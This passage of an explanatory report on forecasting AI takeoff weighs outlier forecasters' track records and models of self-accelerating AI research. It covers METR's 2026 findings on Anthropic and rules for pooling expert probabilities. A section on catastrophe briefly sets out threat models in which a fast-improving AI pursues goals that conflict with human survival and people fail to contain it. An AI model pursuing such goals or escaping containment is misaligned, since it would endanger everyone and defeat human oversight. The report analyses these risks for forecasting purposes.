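A forecaster who had trusted the two men equally and considered the bet a fair test of their judgement would move from 50–50 to 67–33 in Yudkowsky's favour. Christiano came to think this change was too large, because neither man had thought carefully about the question and the bet tested a few hours' guesswork more than their theories of AI. One commenter suggested a likelihood ratio of 1.05 instead of 2. Both men thought that AI would probably fail, so both had poor Brier scores, 0.71 for Yudkowsky and 0.85 for Christiano (lower is better).

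Yudkowsky wasn't much of an outlier on this question either. Christiano suspected that most people working in deep learning would put the probability above 16%, and said this made him uneasy about the bet. A play-money market on the result stood at 58% soon after it opened, then one trader pushed it down to 40%.

Yudkowsky and Christiano had tried to find better tests. Yudkowsky named several outcomes he thought were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within a four-year period before the world ended. But Yudkowsky could hardly collect on a bet against that until disaster was imminent. They couldn't find a clean disagreement that would resolve in time and on which Yudkowsky was more confident, so they settled on a bet that was only loosely connected to takeoff.

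### The authors of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* made more predictions that forecasters can check, and the early ones overestimated the pace of progress. One commenter on tdo's post noted that the scenario's curve showed the best score on a leading coding benchmark rising from about 64% in spring 2025 to 85% by the end of August. The actual score reached 75%, about half the predicted gain. Another commenter pointed out that the steeper of the authors' curves for the time horizon at 80% success reached four hours by the end of 2025. The measurement in May 2026 was 3 hours 6 minutes, so the curve was at least four months early.

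Greenblatt had also thought very fast progress was plausible for 2025, perhaps reaching a 50% horizon of eight hours by August. The actual figure was less than a third of that. People who doubted the boldest forecasts for 2025 were right.

By November 2026 the comparison had changed. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put the doubling that METR reported at Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario's schedule. METR gave a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times for the increase and thought AI's help with research probably explained most of it. The estimate is less solid than a test score because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

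*AI 2027* predicted progress months too fast on one measure and possibly months too slow on another. The LEAP panel's median expert expected a coding score to be reached about five years later than it was, and may have been off by more than three years on the time horizon. So far the outliers have made smaller errors, but their most important claims, about superhuman researchers and what follows, remain untested.

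FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* charts how named forecasters' dates moved between 2023 and 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, moved theirs later during 2025, then earlier in 2026. Everyone on the chart who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. A forecaster who keeps revising in the same direction is probably underreacting to new evidence, but Kokotajlo and Lifland don't show that pattern over the whole period. Their 2025 revision now looks like a reasonable response to a slow year, though it left them further from what METR later reported.

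### Prominent sceptics

Sceptics tend to give fewer dates and probabilities, which makes their records harder to score. Nate Silver is an exception. He predicted that AI would take 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two (Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*).

In 2026 the institute announced that *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, its test of predictions about real events. The best systems were statistically level with the median forecast of a group of superforecasters. Because a group's median usually beats its individual members, those systems may already beat a typical superforecaster working alone. Cowen's estimate now looks far better than Silver's, though the question isn't completely settled, because professional forecasters on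 Metaculus still beat the best bots in a spring 2026 contest (*FutureEval spring results*).

Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology* with Arvind Narayanan, has a better claim to have been right. He told reporters he wasn't surprised that models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks, and the two had long emphasised the gap between test scores and useful work. However, neither appears to have published a probability for this result in advance, and many people who foresee a fast takeoff expected it too. Kapoor deserves some credit, but he would have earned more with a forecast that others thought unlikely.

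Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu have the latest dates on FutureSearch's chart, in the 2040s when it appeared, and Besiroglu moved his later while most others were moving theirs earlier. Those dates can't be checked for many years. Some late dates rest partly on the claim that AI research can't speed up much without more computing power, which forecasters can already judge. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that the doubling at Anthropic rules out the strongest form of that claim, which he had heard from economists. Milder versions could still be true, since a shortage of computing power could slow progress later.

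### From fast progress to takeoff and catastrophe

Correctly predicting the speed of progress is some evidence about takeoff, and Christiano estimated how strong that evidence would be before he knew the result of his bet. He expected an Olympiad gold to raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. He thought a gold would suggest that progress depended more on engineering effort than on a slow, smooth increase in scale. But he thought it would provide little evidence about whether progress is gradual in areas with heavy investment, because few people had been working on automated proofs.

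Davidson makes a similar distinction about METR's report. He considers it strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. Someone who expected rapid but steady improvement could have predicted every result of 2026. Suppose a believer in sudden takeoff had given those results a 60% chance and a believer in fast, steady progress had given them 50%. The likelihood ratio between the two views is only 1.2, even though both forecasters did much better than someone who had said 10%.

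Short-run accuracy is even more weakly related to views about catastrophe. In the XPT, its correlations with participants' estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero. The most and least accurate quarters of participants didn't differ noticeably in their views about extinction.

The example from the first chapter shows that a good record of predicting the speed of AI progress leaves much of the risk of catastrophe uncertain. The forecaster who gave a fast takeoff a 10% chance had an overall risk of catastrophe of 9.5%. If recent results double the odds of a fast takeoff, its probability rises to about 18% and the overall risk to about 13%. The Olympiad bet, the coding scores and the time horizons don't test the forecaster's estimate of a 50% chance of catastrophe after a fast takeoff, which depends on whether people can control AI systems much more capable than themselves.

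## Examining the reasoning behind an outlying takeoff forecast

Past accuracy is only a rough guide to what will happen once AI does the research, so forecasters also need to examine the outlier's argument. A takeoff forecast combines several claims, and an outlier may disagree with the majority about only one. Writing down each side's probability for each claim makes the disagreement easier to find. The figures in this table are invented, and each is the probability of a claim if the ones above it are true.

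| Claim | Outlier | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to do nearly all AI research by 2035 | 90% | 80% |
| AI research will then speed itself up enough for a takeoff within months | 80% | 15% |
| Nobody will deliberately slow it down | 90% | 80% |
| All three together | 65% | 10% |

Nearly all of the gap comes from the claim that research will speed itself up. Replacing the majority's figure for that claim with the outlier's 80% raises the majority's forecast from 10% to 51%. Replacing the majority's figures for the other two claims instead raises it only to 12%. An outlier who was right about when AI would automate research therefore deserves little extra weight on this forecast, unless they also have good reasons to expect research to speed itself up.

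Koçak and colleagues distinguish root disagreements from derivative ones, which would disappear if the parties settled the root. Two experts may seem to disagree about economic growth, unemployment and military power after takeoff when they disagree only about feedback. A forecaster who counted these as four separate disputes would overestimate how unusual the outlier's view is.

### How strong the feedback is

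Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson published a simple model of this feedback in 2025 for the research organisation Forethought. They ask what happens if AI takes over AI research while the number of chips stays fixed, so that only software can improve. By software they mean the algorithms, data and training methods behind an AI system. They count software as having doubled when the same chips can do twice as much useful work.

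The important quantity, r, is the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. Good ideas become harder to find, so each doubling takes more research than the last. But better software also lets AI do more research. The calculation has three steps:

1. To double the software, total research must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before.
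2. Once the software has doubled, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research goes twice as fast.
3. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last.

If r is 1.2, each doubling needs 1.78 times as much research as the last, but the research goes twice as fast, so the doubling takes about 11% less time. Ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times better, take about 6 times as long as the first one. If r is 0.7, each doubling needs 2.69 times as much research as the last and takes about 35% longer, so ten doublings take about 53 times as long as the first.

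| r | Length of each doubling | Ten doublings if the first takes a month | Ten doublings if the first takes six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 11% shorter than the last | 6 months | 3 years |
| 1.0 | Same as the last | 10 months | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 35% longer than the last | 4.5 years | 27 years |

The speed of takeoff depends on the starting speed as well as on r, though people often treat r = 1 as the line between an explosion and a fizzle. With r at 1.2, ten doublings take three years if the first takes six months. If the first doubling takes one month, the first three take only about four months even with r at 0.7, which could be alarming enough. An outlier who shows that feedback exists has therefore not shown that takeoff will be fast.

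Nobody has measured r for research done entirely by AI. The available estimates come from fields where people can compare the growth of research effort with improvements in software. In 2024 Ege Erdil and two colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated r at about 1.4 for computer vision and about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, which fall on opposite sides of 1. Research effort is hard to count, and neither field is much like building a large language model. The vision figure may understate r in a takeoff, because it covers only training efficiency and leaves out other ways of making AI more capable. It may also overstate r, because vision researchers had more computing power to experiment with each year.

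In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden use a range for r of 0.4 to 3.6, with a midpoint of 1.2 on a logarithmic scale. If r is equally likely to fall anywhere on that scale, it has about a 58% chance of being above 1. Their model also includes the initial speed-up from automating research, the distance to the limits of software, and the diminishing returns from running many AIs in parallel. They estimate about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten years into less than one. Someone who thinks the ten-year compression is likely should be able to explain which of these inputs Davidson and Houlden got wrong.

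### Chips, and the work AI can't do

AI systems that do research need chips to run experiments as well as to think. If a company had a million of these systems but no more chips than before, many of the systems might spend their time waiting for results.

In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Labour includes the work of AI, and compute is the computing power used for research. With compute fixed, doubling labour raises the speed of progress by only 46%. If r is 1.2, each software doubling then takes 22% longer than the last, whereas it would take 11% less time if progress were proportional to labour. The first ten doublings together take about 28 times as long as the first alone. Progress would accelerate only if r were above about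 1.8.

People who expect a fast takeoff reply that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If a new training method halves it, the same chips can run twice as many experiments, and doublings get shorter again. But this works only if small experiments are good enough for testing new ideas. If researchers have to use models close to the size of the largest ones, each test will still need a lot of computing power.

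We can't yet tell from past data whether labour can replace compute. In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied several leading AI companies and found that it could do so easily if researchers needed only a certain total amount of compute, but hardly at all if they needed experiments at the scale of the largest models. A forecaster with an outlying view should therefore say which kind of experiment they think matters. Anyone using a published value of r should also check whether it was already lowered to allow for fixed compute, to avoid counting the shortage twice.

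Tasks that AI can't do also limit how much it can speed up research. Suppose AI speeds up 90% of a researcher's work a hundredfold and doesn't affect the other 10%. The researcher then works about 9 times as fast, and would work at most 10 times as fast even if the 90% took no time at all. In a discussion of coding at Anthropic started by Thomas Kwa of METR, one reader worked through a similar case. If half of the job is something other than coding, and coding can't substitute for it, even instant coding can at most double the amount of code people produce. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions, and people can often find new uses for work that now takes little time. But an outlier who expects a hundredfold speed-up has to explain how AI will take over almost all of the work, including choosing what to work on.

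### Erdil's case for a slower course

Erdil also expects AI to transform the economy eventually. His case for a slower course, set out in essays and interviews since 2025, is based on AI's past progress. Since about 2010, developers have increased the computing power used to train leading systems by many orders of magnitude, and abilities such as fluent writing and step-by-step reasoning appeared along the way. He thinks AI still lacks several abilities that human workers have, and that each may need another large increase in computing power. Companies can't keep up that rate of increase for long, because the cost would soon become a noticeable share of the world economy.

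Erdil also doubts that software can advance rapidly without more compute. Research effort and compute have grown together, so it is hard to know how much either would have achieved alone, and some algorithms may be discoverable or useful only on large machines. Research also takes more than abstract reasoning. By the time AI can do all of AI research, Erdil expects it to be capable of most other jobs, which are worth far more money. He therefore expects growth to come mainly from AI working throughout the economy, including in the factories that make more chips. His collaborator Tamay Besiroglu has compared talking about an "intelligence explosion" to calling the industrial revolution a horsepower explosion.

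Much of this reasoning depends on the claim that labour can't replace compute, and a forecaster who rejects that claim should move a long way from Erdil's view. The argument about missing abilities is separate and could be right even if r is high, because the feedback can't start until AI can do the research.

### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project's model begins with today's AI and estimates when AI will automate research, the point at which Eth and Davidson's calculation starts. In mid-2026 the group published a simplified version based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The group assumes that the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 doubles at regular intervals until AI can replace human programmers entirely.

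Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 at the point of replacement. The excess over 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which is a little over four doublings and takes about 21 months. If the current uplift were only 1.04, which Kokotajlo considered roughly the lowest plausible figure, the growth would take about 44 months. The difference of nearly two years depends on how much AI was already helping programmers in 2026, which people can at least try to measure. Sarma and colleagues want independent researchers to test influential takeoff models in this way, by changing the assumptions and showing how much the answers change.

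The full model also includes compute, human labour and AI's research taste (its skill at choosing which experiments to run). It continues past the automation of coding to AI that outperforms top experts. In the mid-2026 version, the group added the time it takes to train a new model before anyone benefits from a better method, which made very fast takeoffs less likely in the model.

The authors adjusted the model's output to reach their own forecasts. Eli Lifland lengthened his forecast to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of data. Brendan Halstead set a minimum takeoff length of six months in a quarter of his simulations, in case of delays that nobody had thought of. He also capped the longest takeoffs, because AI might speed up chip production. These adjustments are judgement calls, but the authors published them, so readers can remove any they disagree with.

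Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident because three methods, based on coding uplift, task length and company revenue, gave almost the same date for automated coding. But he chose the inputs for all three, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent people would be.

### What the late 2026 evidence tests

To estimate how quickly Anthropic's models were improving, METR staff spent eleven weeks there and interviewed about fifteen employees. Their main measure was an index that combines many test scores. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models gave an estimate of 1.4, perhaps because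 Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. The result is therefore evidence about the starting speed in the feedback model, but much weaker evidence about r. The value of r determines whether progress will keep accelerating, and an average speed for one year doesn't show whether it still is. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR saw nothing that would clearly stop progress from speeding up again in the coming year. That favours those who expect strong feedback, but outsiders can't examine the redacted evidence behind it.

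In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Capabilities depend on training compute as well as software, so doubling the overall pace means software must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast. If labour and compute matter equally in finding those improvements, labour has to become four to nine times as productive. Ideas have also become harder to find since the acceleration began, which brings her rough estimate to ten. She compares this to giving each researcher ten days of work for every calendar day, which is worth more than hiring nine colleagues. Anthropic's staff informally reported an uplift of about 12. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

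Tadepalli objects that this leaves out the compute used for research, as distinct from the compute used to train the final models. Once AI made its researchers more productive, Anthropic had good reason to give them more chips. Suppose software progress has become 2.5 times as fast. If research compute had stayed on its old trend, labour would have to be 5.3 times as productive under Greenblatt's formula. If research compute had risen to three times that trend, labour would have to be only about 2.2 times as productive, and this productivity gain would explain about 46% of the acceleration on a log scale. Tadepalli likewise puts AI's share below half.

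These numbers matter for the dispute between Kokotajlo and Erdil. If Anthropic got much of its acceleration by giving researchers more chips, METR's result is weaker evidence that research could keep accelerating without more chips. Figures for Anthropic's monthly research compute would help settle the dispute more than another benchmark score would.

The evidence from OpenAI bears mainly on tasks that are hard to automate. In September 2026, the company announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and judged which results to pursue, and OpenAI warned that overall progress probably wouldn't keep pace with its measures of coding and experiments. In a November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, it estimated that by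 October agents were completing 46% of the tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

The rise from 23% to 46% in seven months supports the view that the remaining obstacles will be overcome quickly. But researchers choose which tasks to hand over, so a success rate on those tasks can't show how much of the whole job AI could do. The agents also use computing power that is then unavailable for experiments. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the heaviest users at OpenAI ran up costs of as much as $23,000 a day.

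### From a fast takeoff to a catastrophe

Someone who expects AI to improve quickly needs further claims to conclude that it will probably kill everyone. For example, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, yet agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

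Koçak and colleagues collected 209 conclusions about existential risk from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast, of which 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. Roman Yampolskiy, one of the pessimists, argues that AI will eventually modify itself, that controlling it permanently would require software that stays free of bugs for a century or more, and that people would get no second chance after a failure. Yann LeCun answers that breakthroughs spread quickly, so nobody keeps a decisive lead, and that people's own AI assistants could block attacks by hostile AI. Someone could accept a six-month takeoff and still agree with LeCun on both points, though a faster takeoff would leave less time for breakthroughs to spread.

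Suppose a pessimist thinks that after a fast takeoff, the AI has an 80% chance of pursuing goals that conflict with people's survival. If it does, the pessimist sees an 80% chance that people fail to contain it, and if they fail, an 80% chance that they can't recover. The chance of catastrophe after a fast takeoff is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. A reader who puts each chance at 50% gets 12.5%. New evidence about r should change neither figure much.

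Splitting an argument into steps can also make a risk look too small. An AI that people failed to contain would probably be harder to recover from than an average one, so forecasters should raise the probability of each later step to account for the earlier ones. They also have to add the probabilities of any other routes to catastrophe, which may include a government using advanced AI to seize power.

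Speakers leave many of these steps unstated. In the full collection, which covers all topics, 76% of conclusions depended on at least one unstated premise. Speakers left out about a third of their claims about cause and effect, but only about 5% of their forecasts. A listener may therefore hear exactly when a speaker expects superintelligence to arrive but have to guess why the speaker thinks it would be dangerous. Pessimists gave slightly longer arguments than optimists, averaging 5.85 premises to 5.47, but the study did not test whether either side's premises were true.

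### A checklist for a careful outlier

A forecaster can ask four things about an outlier's argument:

1. Does it state its assumptions, with a probability or range for each?
2. Has the outlier made predictions that most other people would expect to fail?
3. Does it answer the best objection, in terms the objector would accept?
4. Has the outlier published revisions, with dates and reasons?

Nobody has tested these signs on takeoff forecasts, because too few of those forecasts have resolved. The evidence for them comes from shorter-range forecasts and laboratory experiments, and it is stronger for some signs than for others.

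The evidence that stating assumptions improves estimates is mixed. Donald MacGregor and Scott Armstrong found in 1994 that breaking a problem into parts made people's estimates more accurate when the quantity was unfamiliar and very large. On easier problems, it didn't help and could make estimates less accurate. Takeoff is unfamiliar, but precise inputs to a model can make it easy to overlook that the value of r is a guess. Stating assumptions is still valuable because other people can check them.

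Risky predictions make it possible to measure an expert's accuracy, but making them is not evidence of accuracy. A 2010 study by Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang found that economic forecasters who had correctly predicted extreme outcomes tended to have worse records overall. People who often predict extremes will sometimes be right, so a forecaster should look at every risky prediction the outlier has made. The same applies to a sceptic who correctly predicts that AI will stall.

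Some experimental evidence supports answering objections. In a 1980 study, Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff asked people to write down reasons for and against their answers to quiz questions. People's confidence became more realistic when they wrote reasons against an answer, but not when they wrote reasons in favour. An outlier can still answer a weak objection well, so it helps to ask someone who disagrees with them for the best objection. Against a fast takeoff, that person would probably name the shortage of compute for experiments. Against Erdil's view, they may now name the acceleration at Anthropic.

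Visible revisions have the best support of the four. Pavel Atanasov and colleagues reported in 2020 that people who made frequent, small changes to their forecasts in geopolitical tournaments were more accurate than people who made rare, large ones. Those forecasters were updating on a steady flow of news about questions that soon resolved. A large change can be right when the new evidence is strong, as METR's report may have been. An outlier can also revise just to match their friends, so the reasons given for a revision matter more than how often the forecaster revises. If Kokotajlo moves a date because a new measurement changed one input to the model, a forecaster can make the same change and see whether the new date follows.

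## Calculating the weight: pooling rules and worked numbers

After checking an outlier's record and argument, a forecaster still has to choose a probability. A pooling rule is a formula that combines several probabilities into one. If nine experts put the probability of a fast takeoff at 2% and a tenth puts it at 95%, four common pooling rules give results from 2% to 11.3%.

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
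|---|---|---|
| Median | Put the answers in order and take the midpoint of the fifth and sixth | 2% |
| Trimmed mean | Drop the highest and lowest answers and average the other eight | 2% |
| Mean of log odds | Convert the answers to log odds, average them and convert back | 3.9% |
| Arithmetic mean | Add the probabilities and divide by ten | 11.3% |

The log odds of 2% are −3.89 and those of 95% are 2.94, so the mean is (9 × −3.89 + 2.94) ÷ 10, or −3.21. That corresponds to odds of about 1 to 25, or a probability of 3.9%. Forecasters also call this rule the geometric mean of odds, because it is the same as multiplying the ten odds and taking the tenth root.

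### Why one expert might disagree with nine

The median makes sense if the size of a disagreement carries no information. It would still be 2% if the dissenter had said 3%, or if three more experts had joined the dissenter at 95%. A fourth would raise it to 48.5%.

A trimmed mean protects against mistakes, such as an expert misreading the question or typing 95 instead of 5. But when a careful outlier has published an argument for 95%, the forecaster knows the number isn't a mistake.

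The mean of log odds suits experts who report all-things-considered estimates and can be trusted to give extreme probabilities only when they have strong evidence. If the dissenter had said 99.9% instead of 95%, this rule would give 5.7% instead of 3.9%, while the arithmetic mean would rise only from 11.3% to 11.8%.

The arithmetic mean suits cases where experts work from rival theories, exactly one theory is right, and the forecaster has no idea which. The online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers someone who knows nothing about a subject and hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another. It favours the arithmetic mean, 5.5%, over the mean of log odds, 3.2%. The 5.5% answer is right if one expert is wrong and the listener can't tell which.

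No formula is right in every case. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol are each dealt one card from a jack, a queen and a king, and the highest card wins. Ann and Bob each look only at their own card and say Carol has a 50% chance of winning, which means neither of them has the king. Carol must have it, so she is certain to win, yet all four rules give 50%. To combine the two answers correctly, a listener has to know what evidence each person had.

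### Which rules have scored best

In 2014, Ville Satopää and colleagues compared these rules on 69 questions about world politics with known answers, using forecasts from about 1,300 people. The mean of log odds had better Brier scores than the median or the arithmetic mean. Extremizing, which multiplies the mean log odds by a factor greater than 1 to push the result away from 50%, improved the scores further. The reasoning is that if each person holds a different piece of the evidence, each will be cautious, but the group as a whole knows enough to be more confident than its members.

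The best factor in those data was between about 1.2 and 3.9. Over that range, the pooled forecast for the ten takeoff experts falls from 2.4% to about 1 in 290,000, and any factor above 1.21 puts it below all ten experts' own forecasts. A forecast that low would be reasonable if the nine experts at 2% had each relied on separate evidence, but experts on takeoff mostly read the same papers, so a forecaster has little reason to extremize their answers.

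A later comparison used about 850 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The mean of log odds had a Brier score of 0.130, the median 0.134 and the arithmetic mean 0.138. Extremizing by a factor of 2.5 made the score slightly worse. Giving more weight to recent forecasts improved the log-odds rule from 0.130 to 0.116, a larger gain than switching from the worst of the three rules to the best. In David Seaver's 1978 experiment with trivia questions, the log-odds and arithmetic means did about equally well. The individual answers ranged only from 5% to 95%, and the two rules seldom differ much in that range.

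This evidence favours the mean of log odds as a default for ordinary forecasting questions. But most of the questions resolved within a year or two, and the forecasters were mainly estimating the likelihood of familiar kinds of events. Experts on takeoff, by contrast, disagree about how AI research works. No collection of resolved questions contains many cases where nine people said 2% and the tenth had a worked-out theory that implied 95%.

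### The mixture method

A forecaster can instead ask directly how likely the outlier's model is to be right. Call that probability w. If the outlier's model is right, the chance of a fast takeoff is 95%, and if the majority's model is right, it is 2%. The overall probability is then

p = (1 − w) × 0.02 + w × 0.95 = 0.02 + 0.93w

| Chance that the outlier's model is right (w) | Probability of a fast takeoff (p) |
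|---|---|
| 1.2% | 3.1% |
| 5% | 6.7% |
| 20% | 20.6% |

These values of w come from the chapter on minority positions in science, which used 5% as the middle of the starting range and 20% for a majority hardly worth deferring to. The probability w differs from the weight defined in the first chapter, which was the share of the distance to the outlier, in log odds, that a forecaster moves. With w at 5%, a forecaster moves from 2% to 6.7%, which is about 18% of that distance.

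The formula also makes the four pooling rules easier to compare. The median corresponds to a w of zero, the mean of log odds to about 2%, and the arithmetic mean to 10%. A forecaster who picks a rule out of habit has therefore chosen w without giving a reason. For a dispute between rival models, it is better to choose w openly and defend it.

The method works properly only if the 2% and the 95% each come from one model. If the nine experts have already allowed for the outlier being right, mixing in the outlier's forecast counts that possibility twice. For example, if they gave the outlier's model a 1% chance, their own model implies only about 1.1%. With w set to 5%, the correct result is then 5.8%, not 6.7%. The error is small here, but it grows with the chance the experts have already given the outlier's model.

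### When the argument itself may be wrong

The mixture formula is a special case of one that Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, developed for calculations of very unlikely disasters. A report that puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion really gives the chance if the report's argument is sound. Write X for the disaster and A for the argument being sound. Then

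P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A)

In their example, the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is, the disaster has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The total probability of disaster is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

One in a thousand may be too low an estimate of the chance that the report's argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as papers in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also describe a safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven that put the risk of one kind of disaster below two in a billion per year. The analysis had about 30 steps, so even a one in ten thousand chance of a mistake at each step would give a 0.3%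 chance of a flaw somewhere. It did have a flaw, because it relied on the Earth and other bodies having survived natural collisions, but nobody would be around to notice if the Earth hadn't. The collider had run for five years before two researchers pointed this out. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, which shows that a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion.

The correction matters most when the calculated probability is tiny. A 2% chance of a fast takeoff isn't tiny, but the chance that experts have misunderstood takeoff is also much greater than one in a thousand. In the earlier middle estimates, the majority account has a 12% chance of being wrong, and 40% of that goes to the outlier. The outlier's model therefore has a 4.8% chance of being right, which leaves 7.2% for other accounts, including ones nobody has thought of. If those accounts also imply a 2% chance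 of a fast takeoff, the total chance is 6.5%. If they imply 30%, it is 8.5%. A forecaster should therefore also estimate how likely a fast takeoff is if neither the majority nor the outlier is right.

A second argument for the same conclusion helps if it can hold even when the first one fails. Experts might expect a slow takeoff both because chips are scarce and because AI can't do some parts of research. If each reason independently had a 12% chance of being wrong, there would be a 1.4% chance that both were wrong. Giving the outlier 40% of that would put the probability of a fast takeoff at 2.5%. But the two reasons are probably not independent, since AI good enough to do all of the research might also find ways to use fewer chips.

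Ord and colleagues note that the same correction lowers extremely high estimates. An outlier who gives 99.99% based on one long argument has made the same mistake as a report that gives one in a billion.

### Updating w when results come in

A forecaster should revise w as the two models' predictions come true or fail. A w of 5% is odds of 1 to 19. An event twice as likely under the outlier's model as under the majority's, a likelihood ratio similar to the Olympiad bet's, would change the odds to 2 to 19. That would raise w to 9.5% and the probability of a fast takeoff from 6.7% to 10.9%.

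Four independent results of this kind multiply the odds by 16, to 16:19. This raises w from 5% to 46%, so a forecaster would consider the two models almost equally credible. The probability of a fast takeoff rises to about 45%.

But results in AI are seldom independent. High scores on several benchmarks may all reflect the same quick improvement, as may the XPT's four AI results. If the four results here all reflect one improvement, they count as one result, and w should rise to 9.5%, not 46%.

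The likelihood ratio also has to compare the outlier's model with the one the majority actually holds. If the majority expected fast, steady progress, the earlier ratio of 1.2 applies, and w rises only from 5% to 5.9%.

Forecasters who keep only a pooled number can go wrong when new evidence arrives. Suppose all ten experts agree that some new evidence is four times as likely if a fast takeoff is coming. Each of the nine moves from 2% to 7.5%, and the dissenter moves from 95% to 98.7%. The arithmetic mean of the new answers is 16.7%. But if the forecaster applies the same evidence to the old mean of 11.3%, the result is 33.8%.

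The gap arises because the dissenter had given the evidence a higher probability than the others had, and so deserves more weight after it appears. Averaging the new answers equally leaves out this change in weight. If the forecaster raises the dissenter's share from 10% to about 29%, as the evidence warrants, the new answers also average 33.8%. The mean of log odds gives 13.9% whether the forecaster pools before or after the update, which is one reason statisticians like it. However, its weights stay fixed, so an expert whose theory keeps predicting correctly gains no influence.

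### Experts who share their sources

Nine experts who say 2% provide less evidence than nine independent studies would. Statisticians can estimate how much less if they know how closely the experts' errors go together. Let c be the correlation between any two experts' errors, from 0 if the errors are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. The average of n such experts is as accurate as the average of this many independent ones:

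n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)c)

The formula comes from the variance of an average. Averaging n independent estimates divides the variance of a single estimate by n. When the errors are correlated, the variance falls only to (1 + (n − 1)c) ÷ n times that of a single estimate, and the formula is the reciprocal of that fraction.

With a correlation (c) of 0.5, the nine experts count as 9 ÷ 5, or 1.8. Adding more people hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1 ÷ c. A panel of 300 would count as just under two. Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler described this limit in 1985. Nobody has measured c for takeoff, but both experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on most of the AI questions that have resolved, so their errors are related.

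If the nine count as 1.8 and the outlier counts as one, the weighted arithmetic mean rises from 11.3% to 35%, and the mean of log odds from 3.9% to 19%. A forecaster who favors the outlier has to apply the same correction to the outlier's supporters. Suppose four followers join the outlier at 95%, having learned the argument from the outlier's essays. With a correlation of 0.9 among them, the five count as 5 ÷ 4.6, or about 1.1.

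| How the forecaster counts | Majority | Outlier's side | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone counts as one | 9 | 5 | 35% |
| Discounts only the majority | 1.8 | 5 | 70% |
| Discounts both sides | 1.8 | 1.1 | 37% |

Discounting one side and not the other doubles the answer.

A forecaster who took w from the historical record should be careful about also applying this correction. Geologists and doctors shared textbooks and teachers too, so a base rate from their disputes already reflects a good deal of correlation. The correction justifies a higher w only if takeoff experts depend on one another more than those scientists did.

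The formula also gives a rough discount for correlated results. Four results with a correlation of 0.5 count as 1.6 independent results. Each has a likelihood ratio of 2, so together they multiply the odds by about 3 instead of 16. That would raise w from 5% to about 14%.

### Weighting experts by their scores

So far each expert has counted equally except for shared sources. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, developed the best-known alternative, called the classical model. Engineers and public health agencies use it when they need a number and have little data. It works as follows:

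1. An analyst writes calibration questions from the experts' own field. The analyst knows the answers, or soon will, and the experts don't.
2. Each expert gives a range of values for every calibration question and for the question the analyst really wants answered.
3. The analyst scores each expert on statistical accuracy, meaning how well the true values fit the stated ranges, and on how informative the ranges are.
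4. The two scores multiplied together determine the expert's weight. Experts whose accuracy falls below a cutoff get a weight of zero.

If an expert gives 90% ranges for 20 quantities, about two of the true values should fall outside them. If eight do, the expert is almost certainly overconfident, because a well-calibrated person would miss eight or more only about 0.04% of the time. That expert would probably get no weight in the pooled forecast, however famous they were.

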